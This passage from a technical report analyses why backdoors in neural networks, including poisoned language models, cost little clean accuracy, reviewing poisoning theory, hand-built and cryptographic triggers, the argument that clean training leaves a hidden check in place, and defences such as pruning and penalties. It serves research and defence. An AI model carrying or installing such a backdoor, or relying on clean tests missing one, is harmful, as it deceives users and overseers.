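In *Subnet Replacement*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) overwrite a very narrow subnetwork of the finished model with one trained separately to react to the trigger, without adding neurons or retraining the whole model. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines the new subnetwork as one that should produce a large signal when the trigger is present and remain inactive on natural inputs.

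The loss from such a replacement has two parts. Let A_original be the model's clean accuracy before the attack, A_off its accuracy with the old subnetwork switched off, and A_replaced its accuracy with the new one in place. Then

A_original − A_replaced = (A_original − A_off) + (A_off − A_replaced)

The first bracket measures the accuracy lost by removing the original neurons. The second measures the accuracy lost when the new subnetwork reacts to clean inputs, and is zero if it never does. A total drop near zero usually means that both losses are small, though the new subnetwork could in principle compensate by chance for the removed neurons.

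The effect on clean accuracy should depend heavily on the width of the original network. A subnetwork that takes one channel per layer uses 1.6% of a layer with 64 channels but 12.5% of a layer with eight. Replacing progressively wider subnetworks would show the width at which clean accuracy starts to fall.

### Added capacity and existing capacity

An added component brings its own capacity, so it can leave clean accuracy unchanged even if the original network has none to spare. This applies to the signature check, TrojanNet and the language model that carries a malicious twin. Their little or no loss of clean accuracy is not evidence that ordinary networks have spare capacity. TrojanNet does show that a backdoor can need very little capacity, since its 32 hidden neurons can recognise thousands of patterns. Only a network with almost no spare capacity would lack room for a rule of that size.

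The architectural backdoor also keeps all the original layers, so if its 1.2-point loss is real, a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. False signals from the added path are a better explanation.

A replaced component is more informative because it takes over neurons that the network already had. Hong and colleagues, who edit weights by hand, look for neurons that hardly affect clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues claim that their method works on any model of a given architecture, whatever its weights, so it cannot depend on finding such neurons. If clean accuracy barely falls, the network can do without a narrow subnetwork even when the attacker doesn't search for a useless one.

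That still wouldn't tell us how many backdoors the network could hold. Ten subnetworks might each be removable on their own because the other nine do the same work, while removing all ten would ruin the network. Spare capacity also includes the ability to learn another rule, which this attack doesn't test because the attacker trains the new part elsewhere and then installs it.

The random-feature backdoor uses existing capacity in another way, without adding or removing anything. Many sets of random weights work equally well for the main task, so the attacker can choose a set with a secret pattern. The same weights then serve both the main task and the backdoor, without reducing average accuracy. But these weights are never trained, so the result provides little evidence about how much spare capacity remains in a network whose weights have all been fitted to a task.

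### The objection that nobody trained these backdoors

The attacker designs the check or detector in these backdoors, whereas most of the other backdoors in this report are learned through ordinary training on poisoned data. Learning a rule may reduce clean accuracy more than installing one.

Kaneko makes the objection precise for backdoors installed only through the labels of poisoned examples. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains the model on inputs labelled according to V, and anyone can then check whether the backdoor fires on a new input. Together these steps form an algorithm that learns V from examples. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning attack of this kind can install the backdoor.

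He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules of the same mathematical form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack worked, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could reconstruct the rule. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

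The hardest cryptographic triggers therefore have no counterpart among models poisoned through their labels, and we can't infer from their negligible effect on clean accuracy how much learning an ordinary trigger reduces it. Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from triggered inputs, which a user with only clean inputs doesn't have.

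The reply to the objection is that the proofs were meant to settle whether clean tests can rule out a backdoor, regardless of how it got there. For any network that passes a clean test, an attacker could build a backdoored one that would almost certainly have given the same answers. A larger test set doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that checks a loan classifier on a sample of ordinary applications. The bank learns how accurate the classifier is on such applications, but not whether the supplier can get any application approved by changing a few digits.

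The signature check is also relevant to Carlsmith's argument that training might remove a hidden aim because the aim lowers performance. The check never fires on clean inputs, so in most natural versions a small change to its weights doesn't change the output on those inputs. The gradient is then zero, and further training on clean data leaves the check in place. A penalty on large weights or extra computation might still weaken or remove it, since neither penalty depends on the network's answers.

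A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the network's outputs over many copies of each input with random noise added. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this prevents small changes to an input from having a large effect on the output. It works only if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. Because more noise makes the outputs less accurate, this defense can reduce clean accuracy even if the backdoor itself does not.

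## Learning theory: when poisoned data costs nothing and when it must cost something

Hand-built backdoors preserve clean accuracy because the attacker designs the check for the trigger. When a network instead learns a backdoor from poisoned data, the loss of clean accuracy depends on what the learner can fit and where the clean data lie. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove when a network can learn such a backdoor without losing clean accuracy and when some loss is unavoidable.

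### A learner that fits its training data perfectly

Manoj and Blum consider tasks with two labels, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam. The attacker takes spam emails, adds a trigger that doesn't stop them from being spam, labels them "not spam" and puts them in the training set.

The learner has a fixed collection of classifiers H, called the hypothesis class, and picks one that makes as few errors as possible on the training set. For a neural network, H would contain every function that some setting of the weights can compute. Manoj and Blum also assume that H contains a classifier h* that labels every clean input correctly, so the clean labels contain no noise.

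This is a standard setting in learning theory, known as PAC learning. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, explains the name: with enough examples, the learner's choice is probably (with probability at least 1 − δ) approximately correct (wrong on at most a share ε of inputs). The number of examples needed is of the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

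where VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that members of H can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row, but can't split any four points in all sixteen. Their VC dimension is therefore 3.

### Memorization capacity

Memorization capacity counts the extra rules that H can hold on top of h*. It is the largest k for which there are k separate sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier in H

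- gives the label bᵢ to every input in Xᵢ, for each i, and
- agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

Clean inputs almost never fall in these sets. If a set contained some share of the clean inputs, two classifiers that gave it opposite labels could not both agree with h*. Memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because taking one point from each of the k sets gives k points that H can label in every way.

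The main theorem is that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least one for sets that the attacker can reach with a permitted trigger. Under this condition, H contains a classifier that agrees with h* on clean inputs and gives the attacker's label to every triggered input. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so a learner that minimises training errors must also choose one that makes none. Applying the PAC bound separately to the clean and poisoned examples shows that, with enough of each, the chosen classifier is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always gives the attacker's label to triggered ones.

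The number of poisoned examples in this theorem doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoning rate approaches zero as the clean dataset grows. Souly and colleagues similarly needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents for language models of different sizes, although the theorem doesn't cover how those models learn.

Conversely, if the capacity is zero, any classifier in H that carries the backdoor makes errors on clean data. If triggered inputs sometimes occur among the clean ones, the classifier gets those wrong. If they never do, it must still disagree with h* somewhere on the clean data, because otherwise the two classifiers together would imply a capacity of at least one.

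A capacity of k lets the attacker insert k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The amount of poisoned data needed per trigger grows only with the logarithm of k. In the multi-trigger experiments on ImageNet, going from 1,000 to 2,000 triggers didn't noticeably raise this amount.

### Directions that clean data never use

Suppose an input has three coordinates, the third is always zero in clean data, and the correct label is the sign of the first, which lies between −5 and 5. The classifier

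sign(x₁ − 10x₃)

is right on every clean input, because the second term vanishes. If the trigger sets x₃ to 1, the score is at most −5 and the label is always negative. The backdoor costs nothing.

Manoj and Blum show that the same construction works for linear classifiers in d dimensions when the clean data span only s of them. Each of the d − s unused directions can carry its own trigger with either label, so the capacity is at least d − s. The dark corner of handwritten-digit images is one example, and Gu and colleagues found no measurable loss of clean accuracy in their networks when they placed a trigger there.

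The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because a trigger in a random direction lies almost entirely in them if d is much larger than s. The required d is on the order of s log(s/δ)/γ², where the margin γ is the smallest distance between a clean input and the boundary.

A small trigger needs large weights, however, so limiting the weights can remove the capacity. Suppose every training example must score at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and the weight vector can have length at most 1/γ. A spam email must then score −1 or less and its triggered copy, labelled "not spam", at least 1, so the trigger has to raise the score by at least 2. But a trigger no longer than γ can raise it by at most γ × (1/γ) = 1, so no permitted classifier fits both examples. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two the classifier will fail to fit, but it shows that capacity depends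 on how a model is trained as well as on how many weights it has.

### A learner with nothing to spare

Capacity can also come from unused sign changes. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and H contains functions that change sign at most d times over that interval. If h* changes sign s times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because flipping the label of a single point takes two sign changes, one on each side.

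A simple example shows how a shortage of capacity can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative between 0.4 and 0.5 and positive elsewhere, which takes two sign changes. The trigger replaces any positive input with 0.9, and the attacker wants that input labelled negative. A learner allowed four sign changes can do this without losing clean accuracy. If it is allowed only two, it does best by labelling the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 positive, which lowers its clean accuracy by ten points.

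But a learner that minimises training errors makes that trade only if it reduces the total number of errors. At a poisoning rate ρ, ignoring the poison misclassifies a share ρ of the training examples, while learning it misclassifies 0.1(1 − ρ). The learner therefore learns the backdoor only if ρ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Below that rate, the lack of capacity makes the backdoor fail and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. In the experiments with many triggers, too, the backdoors usually failed before clean accuracy fell.

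### A dividing line through a disc

Capacity can also be zero. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, when clean data occur everywhere in a convex region (one without dents or holes). Any other boundary would give some clean inputs a different label.

This makes the cost greater than zero, but it may still be tiny. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc, and the correct label depends on whether an input lies above or below a horizontal line through the centre. Turning the line by an angle θ, in radians, misclassifies two thin wedges, which together make up a share

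θ/π

of the disc. For θ = 0.01, that is 0.3% of clean inputs.

A tilt this small is enough for a complete backdoor if the trigger is strong. If the trigger shifts an input to the right by 100 times the disc's radius, the correct label stays the same because the input's height doesn't change. But seen from the centre, every triggered input lies within about 0.01 radians of the original horizontal line, so the tilted line puts all the upper ones on the wrong side. A shift of ten radii would need a tilt of 0.1 radians, which would misclassify 3.2% of clean inputs. With a shift of 1,000 radii, that figure would fall to 0.03%. Image triggers can't be strengthened indefinitely in this way because pixel values have a limited range.

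The result depends on the poisoning rate, as it did for the learner with too few sign changes. With the 100-radius trigger and a rate of 1%, a learner that minimises errors tilts the line almost all the way, and the backdoor works on about 99% of triggered inputs. Below a rate of about 0.25%, the learner makes the fewest errors by leaving the line where it is.

### A limit on the loss at low poisoning rates

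The same reasoning limits the loss for any hypothesis class, with or without spare capacity. Let C(h) be a classifier's error on clean inputs and B(h) the share of poisoned examples on which it doesn't give the attacker's label. With plentiful data, the learner minimises

(1 − ρ) C(h) + ρ B(h)

Let h₀ be the classifier in H with the lowest clean error and h_p the learner's choice. The learner prefers h_p, so its total is no larger than the total for h₀. Since B lies between 0 and 1, rearranging gives

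C(h_p) − C(h₀) ≤ ρ / (1 − ρ)

At a poisoning rate of 1%, clean accuracy therefore drops by at most about one percentage point, and at 10% it drops by at most 11 points. This holds even with noisy labels, and for models of any size.

Real training only approximates this learner, because it minimises a smoother loss on limited data and may not reach the minimum. In BackdoorBench, BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, which is well below the limit. But ResNet-152 lost 1.06 points on Tiny ImageNet at a 0.5% rate, about twice the limit. Limited data or imperfect training presumably caused at least part of that drop.

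A small drop in clean accuracy at a low poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence of spare capacity, since a learner with none would also show a small drop. A backdoor that works at a low poisoning rate is better evidence, because it shows that the model can hold the extra rule while losing little clean accuracy. Otherwise the learner would not have fit the poisoned examples.

### Triggers in places where clean data are rare

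Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, drop the assumption of perfect labels. Each input x has a probability f(x) of belonging to class 1, and the learner estimates f(x). The attacker adds a fixed trigger η to a share ρ of the training inputs and labels them all 0.

Their definitions show what an ideal learner would estimate with unlimited data and no limit on the functions it can fit. If g(x) is the density of clean inputs at x, triggered inputs have density g(x − η) there, and the estimate becomes

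(1 − ρ) g(x) f(x) / [(1 − ρ) g(x) + ρ g(x − η)]

Suppose ρ = 1%. Where clean and triggered inputs are equally dense, the estimate falls by 1%, for example from 0.90 to 0.891, so the predicted class changes only for inputs with f(x) between 0.5 and about 0.505. Where triggered inputs are more than 99 times as dense as clean ones, the estimate falls below one half even for an input that certainly belongs to class 1. The learner then predicts the attacker's label, but clean inputs are rare there.

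The best trigger should therefore move inputs to where clean data are scarce. Wang and colleagues find that, for a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If clean data lie only in a subspace, the trigger can be arbitrarily small, because any step out of the subspace leads to where clean data never occur. The directions out of the subspace are the same unused directions that give linear classifiers their memorization capacity.

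Their definition of a successful attack is fairly loose about clean performance. It requires only that, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's error in estimating f stays within some constant multiple of the clean model's. Both errors may shrink to zero, but at any given training set size the poisoned model's error could be several times larger.

### Two overlapping classes and one quadratic neuron

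*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a model small enough to solve exactly. The inputs form two equal-sized classes, each normally distributed around its centre. The attacker shifts a fraction p of one class by a trigger and gives those inputs the other label. That class is half the data, so p = 0.01 means a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

Distances here are in units of the standard deviation within a class. The two class centres are 2S apart, and a trigger of strength α shifts an input by A = αT, where T converts strength into these units. The shift is in a direction that doesn't help to separate the classes.

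The classifier is a single neuron,

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

which predicts a class from the sign of f and learns by minimising squared error on unlimited data. Seddik and Seddik compare two versions. In the linear one, β is fixed at zero. In the feature-learning one, the direction u lines up with the trigger and training sets β, so the squared term can act as a trigger detector. Lining up u exactly is a simplification. When they let training choose u as well, in one setting, the overlap with the trigger's direction was between 64% and 95% of the maximum.

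Without poisoned data, β is zero in both versions and the boundary lies halfway between the centres, S standard deviations from each. Clean accuracy is then Φ(S), the share of a standard normal distribution below S. This is the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve on these two classes.

With poison, clean accuracy is

Φ(S) + a term proportional to p²

as long as the trigger strength stays fixed. To see why no term is proportional to p, suppose the poison shifts the boundary by a small distance a. One class gains accuracy and the other loses it, and the average is

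[Φ(S + a) + Φ(S − a)] / 2 ≈ Φ(S) − ½ S φ(S) a²

where φ is the normal density. The two first-order changes cancel. More generally, the clean classifier is already at a smooth maximum of accuracy, so any small change in its weights has only a second-order cost. In the disc, by contrast, the accuracy 1 − θ/π has a sharp peak at θ = 0, because the classes meet at the line without overlapping, and the cost is proportional to the tilt.

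The linear version has no unit to detect the trigger, yet it also shows no first-order drop in clean-task accuracy. The absence of a first-order drop therefore doesn't show that a network has spare capacity.

### How strong the trigger must be

Feature learning makes a much larger difference to the trigger. The neuron trained on clean data gives the centre of the attacked class a score of S²/(1 + S²), while the attacker's label is −1. The gap that training has to close is

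G = 1 + S²/(1 + S²) = (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²)

The linear version can put a weight w on the trigger's direction. This changes the score of a triggered input by wA, but clean inputs also vary in that direction, which adds w² to the squared error. Training therefore roughly minimises

w² + (p/2)(G + wA)²

and the result is wA = −G × pA²/(pA² + 2). The squared term adds only β²/2 to the error on clean inputs and changes a triggered score by about βA²/2, which leads in the same way to βA²/2 = −G × pA⁴/(pA⁴ + 4). These shortcuts agree with the limits that Seddik and Seddik derive from the full solution for rare poison and strong triggers. The attack success rate is

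Φ( −S + F (1 + 2S²)/S )

where F is the share of the gap closed: pA²/(pA² + 2) for the linear version and pA⁴/(pA⁴ + 4) with feature learning.

Take S = 1.5, T = 1 and p = 0.01. Clean accuracy is Φ(1.5) = 0.933. For a success rate of 90%, the expression in brackets must equal 1.28, so F must be 0.759. Then

linear: α = √(2 × 0.759 / (0.241 × 0.01)) ≈ 25

feature learning: α = (4 × 0.759 / (0.241 × 0.01))^(1/4) ≈ 6

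For comparison, the two class centres are only 3 units apart. With a hundredth as much poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the linear version and 3.2 times as strong in the feature-learning version. No trigger succeeds more than about 98.5% of the time in either version, because the classes still overlap.

At p = 0.01, the small-fraction formula somewhat underestimates the strength needed with feature learning. In the exact solution, a strength of 6 succeeds only about 80% of the time, and reaching 90% takes a strength of about 7.7. The linear figure remains 25.

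The exact solution also shows that, at 90% attack success, clean accuracy drops by 0.12 points for the linear version and 0.05 points with feature learning. The linear version loses accuracy because it now responds slightly to ordinary variation in the trigger's direction. Neither drop would be visible in a test on 10,000 inputs.

The p² rule describes backdoors that barely work. Once the backdoor works well, the loss grows more slowly, as the exact solution for the linear version with α = 25 shows:

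| Poisoned fraction of the class | Attack success (%) | Clean-accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 77 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 90 | 0.12 |
| 2% | 95 | 0.16 |

If the loss were proportional to p², it would be 16 times as large in the last row as in the first, but it only doubles. Most of the losses that Abad and colleagues measured also grew less than fourfold between rates of 0.5% and 2%, although many were several times larger than those in the table.

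Seddik and Seddik propose feature learning as a reason why it takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to backdoor a language model. It explains only part of that result, because even with feature learning, a twentyfold fall in the poisoned fraction requires a trigger about twice as strong, but the language models' trigger stayed the same.

Their experiments provide limited support for the clean-accuracy result. They trained both versions on artificial data and on data modelled on three image datasets, and clean accuracy changed by at most one point as p rose from 1% to 5%. But the results table includes no model trained without poison and rounds accuracy to whole points. On the data modelled on handwritten digits, accuracy was 97% with feature learning and 85% without. The theory predicts Φ(S) for both, apart from a tiny effect of the poison, so the difference must come from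 something the theory leaves out.

### Noisy labels, limited data and models too small for the task

Manoj and Blum's theorems require a learner that makes no errors on the poisoned training set. With noisy labels, such a learner has to memorize the mislabeled examples as well as the poisoned ones, and both use the same capacity. One could still define memorization capacity relative to the best imperfect classifier, but the proof that a learner finds the backdoor would no longer apply.

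These results also assume plenty of data. The PAC bound requires more clean examples than the VC dimension, and a network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension far larger than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In that case, the theorem gives no guarantee about clean accuracy. Manoj and Blum point out that arguments based on the VC dimension don't explain how neural networks generalise, so their results don't automatically extend to deep learning. Seddik and Seddik avoid the question by assuming unlimited data, which also removes a common cause of lost accuracy, a shortage of clean examples.

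Spare capacity is most doubtful when a model is too small for its main task, and the theorems on memorization capacity exclude that case by assuming that h* is in H. The quadratic neuron doesn't cover it either, because it can achieve the best possible clean accuracy with β at zero, which leaves its squared term free to fit the poisoned data. A small language model trained on a huge amount of text may have no unused part, in which case a backdoor would have to displace something the model uses to predict ordinary text.

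## Experiments that test the spare-capacity explanation

A network with spare capacity should lose little clean accuracy when it learns a backdoor, but a small drop can have other explanations. For example, a network with no spare capacity also loses little when the poisoning rate is low. To find out why the measured drops are small, researchers have to vary one possible cause at a time and see whether the drop changes.

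### Four explanations and their predictions

Backdoors may lower clean accuracy only slightly because networks have spare weights. If so, a backdoor should lower clean accuracy more in a narrow network than in a wide one, and most in a network that needs every weight for its main task. But a network without spare weights may also keep its clean accuracy because it fails to learn the backdoor, as the learner with too few sign changes did at low poisoning rates. A fair comparison between small and large networks therefore requires backdoors that work equally well in both.

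The trigger rule may be so simple that almost any network has spare capacity for it. "A white square in the corner means ship" is much simpler than the rule that separates ships from lorries. If so, the drop in clean-task accuracy should depend on how complicated the trigger rule is and hardly at all on the size of the network.

Triggered inputs may also lie so far from clean ones that the network's answers on them don't affect its answers on clean inputs. If so, clean accuracy should drop when the trigger resembles something in clean inputs, even in a very large network.

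The drop may instead be real but too small for the usual tests to detect, in which case larger test sets and more training runs should reveal it.

These explanations are compatible. For example, a simple rule needs few weights, so a network with only a little spare capacity could still store it.

### Changing the size of the network

Several studies have varied network size and measured how well the backdoor works. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked models that learn to match pictures with captions. A model with one million weights never acquired the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and models with 30 million consistently did. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), a study of federated learning, found that thinner networks were harder to backdoor but also did worse on their main task.

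In another set of networks, however, enough of the training data was poisoned that the backdoor worked equally well at every width. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the data poisoned, and the backdoor worked about 99.5% of the time in all of them. These networks would therefore suit a test of the spare-weights prediction, which would compare each network's clean accuracy with that of an unpoisoned network of the same width.

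These results show that a backdoor needs some capacity, but not that inserting one lowers a small network's clean accuracy, because when capacity was short, the backdoor usually failed.

Comparisons between architectures give the spare-capacity explanation little support. Abad and colleagues found that VGG-19 learned backdoors most readily, which they attribute to it having the most neurons of the four networks they tested. But the networks' losses in clean accuracy don't follow their size. GoogLeNet has by far the fewest weights, yet it lost much less accuracy on Tiny ImageNet than ResNet-152 did. In BackdoorBench, VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 generally lost more accuracy than PreAct-ResNet18, although both have more weights. Architectures differ in much besides size, so these comparisons can't rule out an effect of capacity.

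### Limiting complexity with a penalty

Researchers can also restrict what a model learns without changing its size. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained models to minimise

L_clean + β L_backdoor + λ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights and λ sets a penalty on large ones. They raised β gradually from 0, which ignores the poison, to 1, which gives the poisoned examples full weight. The faster the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β rises from zero, the more readily the model learns the backdoor.

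In a small two-dimensional example, a model with λ = 1 learned the backdoor at a low β, while one with λ = 10 had difficulty learning it until β was close to 1. Tests of the same kind on pairs of classes from three image datasets found a range of settings in which clean accuracy was still high but the backdoor failed. Cinà and colleagues explain that learning the backdoor requires a considerably more complex decision function, which a strong penalty prevents.

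If a penalty can remove the backdoor and leave clean accuracy high, the model had more complexity available than its main task needed. This is fairly direct evidence of spare capacity, at least in simple models. The result is also evidence that a backdoor is not always a simple rule. A small patch is simple to describe, but a model needs large weights for a few pixels to outweigh the rest of the image.

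However, each pair of classes had only 500 test pictures, so at 95% accuracy a single unpaired comparison can't reliably detect a drop below about 2.7 points. Most of the models were linear classifiers or support vector machines. For neural networks, the researchers compared ResNet18 with ResNet50, and training for 10 passes over the data with training for 50, which tests training time as well as model size.

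### Moderate fitting in a language model

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) measured clean accuracy and backdoor success while restricting training in three ways. They adapted RoBERTa, a pre-trained text encoder, to poisoned classification data. To reduce capacity, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights generated through a narrow bottleneck. In other experiments, they trained the whole model for fewer passes over the data or with smaller steps.

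When the triggers were rare words and the attack used one type of added weights, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to four cut the attack success rate from 97% to 8% and lowered clean accuracy on film reviews from 94.51% to 93.68%. The table shows results for two other triggers on the same reviews.

| Bottleneck size | Clean accuracy, sentence trigger (%) | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy, biblical style (%) | Attack success (%) |
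|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.56 | 100 | 94.67 | 86 |
| 4 | 93.96 | 98 | 94.01 | 62 |
| 2 | 92.37 | 65 | 92.59 | 59 |
| 1 | 92.81 | 42 | 91.43 | 61 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the main task, in a "moderate-fitting" stage, and learns the trigger only later. Restricting training can keep the model in the earlier stage, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points with the sentence trigger and 3.2 with the style trigger. Both drops exceed about 1.5 points, the smallest difference that a single comparison on 1,821 sentences can detect.

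The bottleneck probably doesn't limit capacity in the sense that matters here. Let V be the list of all the added weights. In simplified form, the method computes

V = P z

where z is a list of k numbers, k is the bottleneck size, and P is a matrix with one row for each added weight. Training adjusts P as well as z. Even with k = 1, P has as many entries as V, so training could reach any value of V that it could have reached without the bottleneck.

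The bottleneck does change how fast V moves. If z stays fixed, one gradient step of size η on P changes V by

−η ‖z‖² ∇L(V)

where L is the training loss. Since ‖z‖² is a sum of k squares, a narrower bottleneck usually means slower learning. That would explain why reducing the "capacity", the number of passes and the step size all had similar effects. It also fits what the researchers saw inside the model. After training with a bottleneck of one, its internal features looked like those of the wide-bottleneck model early in training.

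The experiment is therefore better evidence about the order of learning than about capacity. It also lacks a model trained on clean data at each bottleneck size, which is needed to measure how much the backdoor lowers clean-task accuracy.

The results at different poisoning rates come closer to measuring the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy, because the bottleneck stays at one. When Zhu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% with a grammatical trigger, attack success rose from 42% to 66% and clean accuracy fell by 0.33 points, or six sentences. With rare-word triggers, raising the poisoning rate from 2.5% to 12.5% left attack success below 15%, yet clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points, nearly all of it at the last increase. That drop may come from a single bad run, or the poisoned examples may have acted as mislabelled data because the model hadn't learned the trigger.

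Zhu and colleagues also replaced the poisoned examples with a second task, sorting 464 news articles by topic. They mixed the articles with 6,920 film-review sentences. With a bottleneck of 32, the model scored 95.42% on the articles and 94.56% on the reviews. The model with the sentence trigger had the same review accuracy, even though spotting a fixed sentence is a much simpler task than sorting news. A large pre-trained model may have enough capacity for both tasks, or may already have learned most of what it needs to sort news.

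### Why poison sometimes comes first

Other experiments found the opposite order of learning. According to Zhu and colleagues, Anti-Backdoor Learning, a 2021 defence, is based on the observation that loss falls much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones in the first few passes through the training data. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with most attacks in BackdoorBench, but not with the small BadNets patch.

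Zhu and colleagues repeated their test on pictures, using a VGG16 network already trained on ImageNet. With small training steps, the network learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures before it learned a patch trigger. They suggest that pre-training had already taught it some ordinary features, an advantage that the networks in the Anti-Backdoor Learning experiments lacked. But neither shorter training nor smaller steps prevented a backdoor whose trigger covered the whole picture.

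A simple linear model shows how both orders can occur. Suppose the trigger has strength a and appears in a share ρ of the examples, while the feature needed for the main task has strength b and appears in the rest. If the two features don't interfere, gradient descent on squared error learns them at rates proportional to

trigger: ρa²

main task: (1 − ρ)b²

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the network learns the trigger first if the trigger's strength, a, is more than three times the main feature's strength, b. A pattern across the whole picture has a large a, and a small patch has a small one. Pre-training raises b because the network already turns the picture into features that separate the classes. Smaller training steps don't change the order in this model, but they spread learning over more passes, so researchers can see the gap between learning the trigger and learning the main feature.

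Fast learning of the trigger suggests that it is an easy rule for that network, which fits the simple-rule explanation. But it doesn't show how much clean accuracy the network loses by the end of training, because a network that learns the trigger first can still learn the main task fully afterwards.

### Neurons that are silent on clean inputs

The most cited evidence for spare capacity comes from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which states that successful backdoors imply spare learning capacity. That inference alone assumes what we want to test, but the paper's pruning experiments add independent evidence from inside the network.

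In "Fine-Pruning" (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reproduced backdoors in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and road signs. In the face and speech networks, they found neurons that responded to triggered inputs but stayed almost silent on clean ones. Gu and colleagues had found such neurons earlier. Liu and colleagues then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with those least active on clean inputs.

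Pruning went through roughly three phases. Removing the first neurons changed neither clean accuracy nor attack success, because neither clean nor backdoored inputs activated them. Later removals weakened the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. Eventually pruning reached neurons needed to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell. In some cases, pruning followed by a little training on clean data reduced attack success to zero and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

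The neurons removed in the earliest phase are direct evidence that the network had unused parts even while it carried a backdoor. However, a backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also designed an attack that puts clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, and pruning alone did not remove that backdoor.

Schneider and colleagues found a similar overlap in their ImageNet networks with a backdoor for every class. They had to prune less than planned because heavier pruning lowered clean accuracy by more than their 2% limit. Several defences lowered clean accuracy more as they removed more of the backdoor. Yet the backdoors themselves had not clearly lowered clean accuracy. A backdoor can evidently share neurons with the main task without reducing clean accuracy much, so silent neurons can't be the whole explanation.

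### Triggers that resemble natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) question whether a backdoor is a special kind of rule. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, they argue that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose 500 training pictures labelled "ship" have a red buoy in the corner. An attacker may have added the buoys, or ships may often sail near them. Either way, the pictures and labels are the same, so the network learns the same thing.

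Seddik and Seddik summarise this argument by calling a backdoor a strong spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data without a real connection to the class. If so, learning a backdoor should reduce clean accuracy about as much as learning any other rare feature, and networks learn many of those. However, the argument is about what can be inferred from training data, and it includes no measurements of clean accuracy.

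The distance between triggered and clean inputs measurably affects clean accuracy. In BackdoorBench, the smallest white patch, which clean pictures probably contain most often, lowered clean accuracy far more than the largest did. Both patches were tested on the same network, apparently with the same number of poisoned pictures, so neither factor can explain the difference.

*Attack of the Tails* gives a mathematical reason why distance matters. Let x be the activations that an input produces at one layer, and W that layer's weights. The attacker wants to add a change Δ to the weights so that every clean training input produces the same output as before, while triggered inputs produce the output they would have had if a small shift ε had been added to x:

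Δ x_clean = 0 and Δ x_triggered = W ε

Subtracting one equation from the other gives Δ(x_triggered − x_clean) = W ε, so

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖W ε‖ / ‖x_triggered − x_clean‖

The closer a triggered input is to a clean one, the more the attacker has to change the weights. The proof that a suitable weight change Δ exists also requires the activations of all the examples to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many neurons as there are examples. The construction therefore relies on spare capacity as well as on the distance between triggered and clean inputs. It preserves the network's behavior only on the clean training inputs, so large weight changes could still harm performance on other clean inputs.

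The same study used rare natural inputs as triggers, such as photographs of one airline's planes labelled as trucks. The attack weakened when honest participants held some of those photographs with correct labels, but stayed fairly strong even when they held half of them.

Seddik and Seddik's model shows how resemblance affects clean accuracy when capacity is fixed. Their alignment measure is 0 when the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and 1 when it points directly towards the input's correct class. The table gives the exact solution for the linear classifier discussed earlier, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 25.

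| Alignment with the correct class | Attack success (%) | Clean-accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 39 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 |

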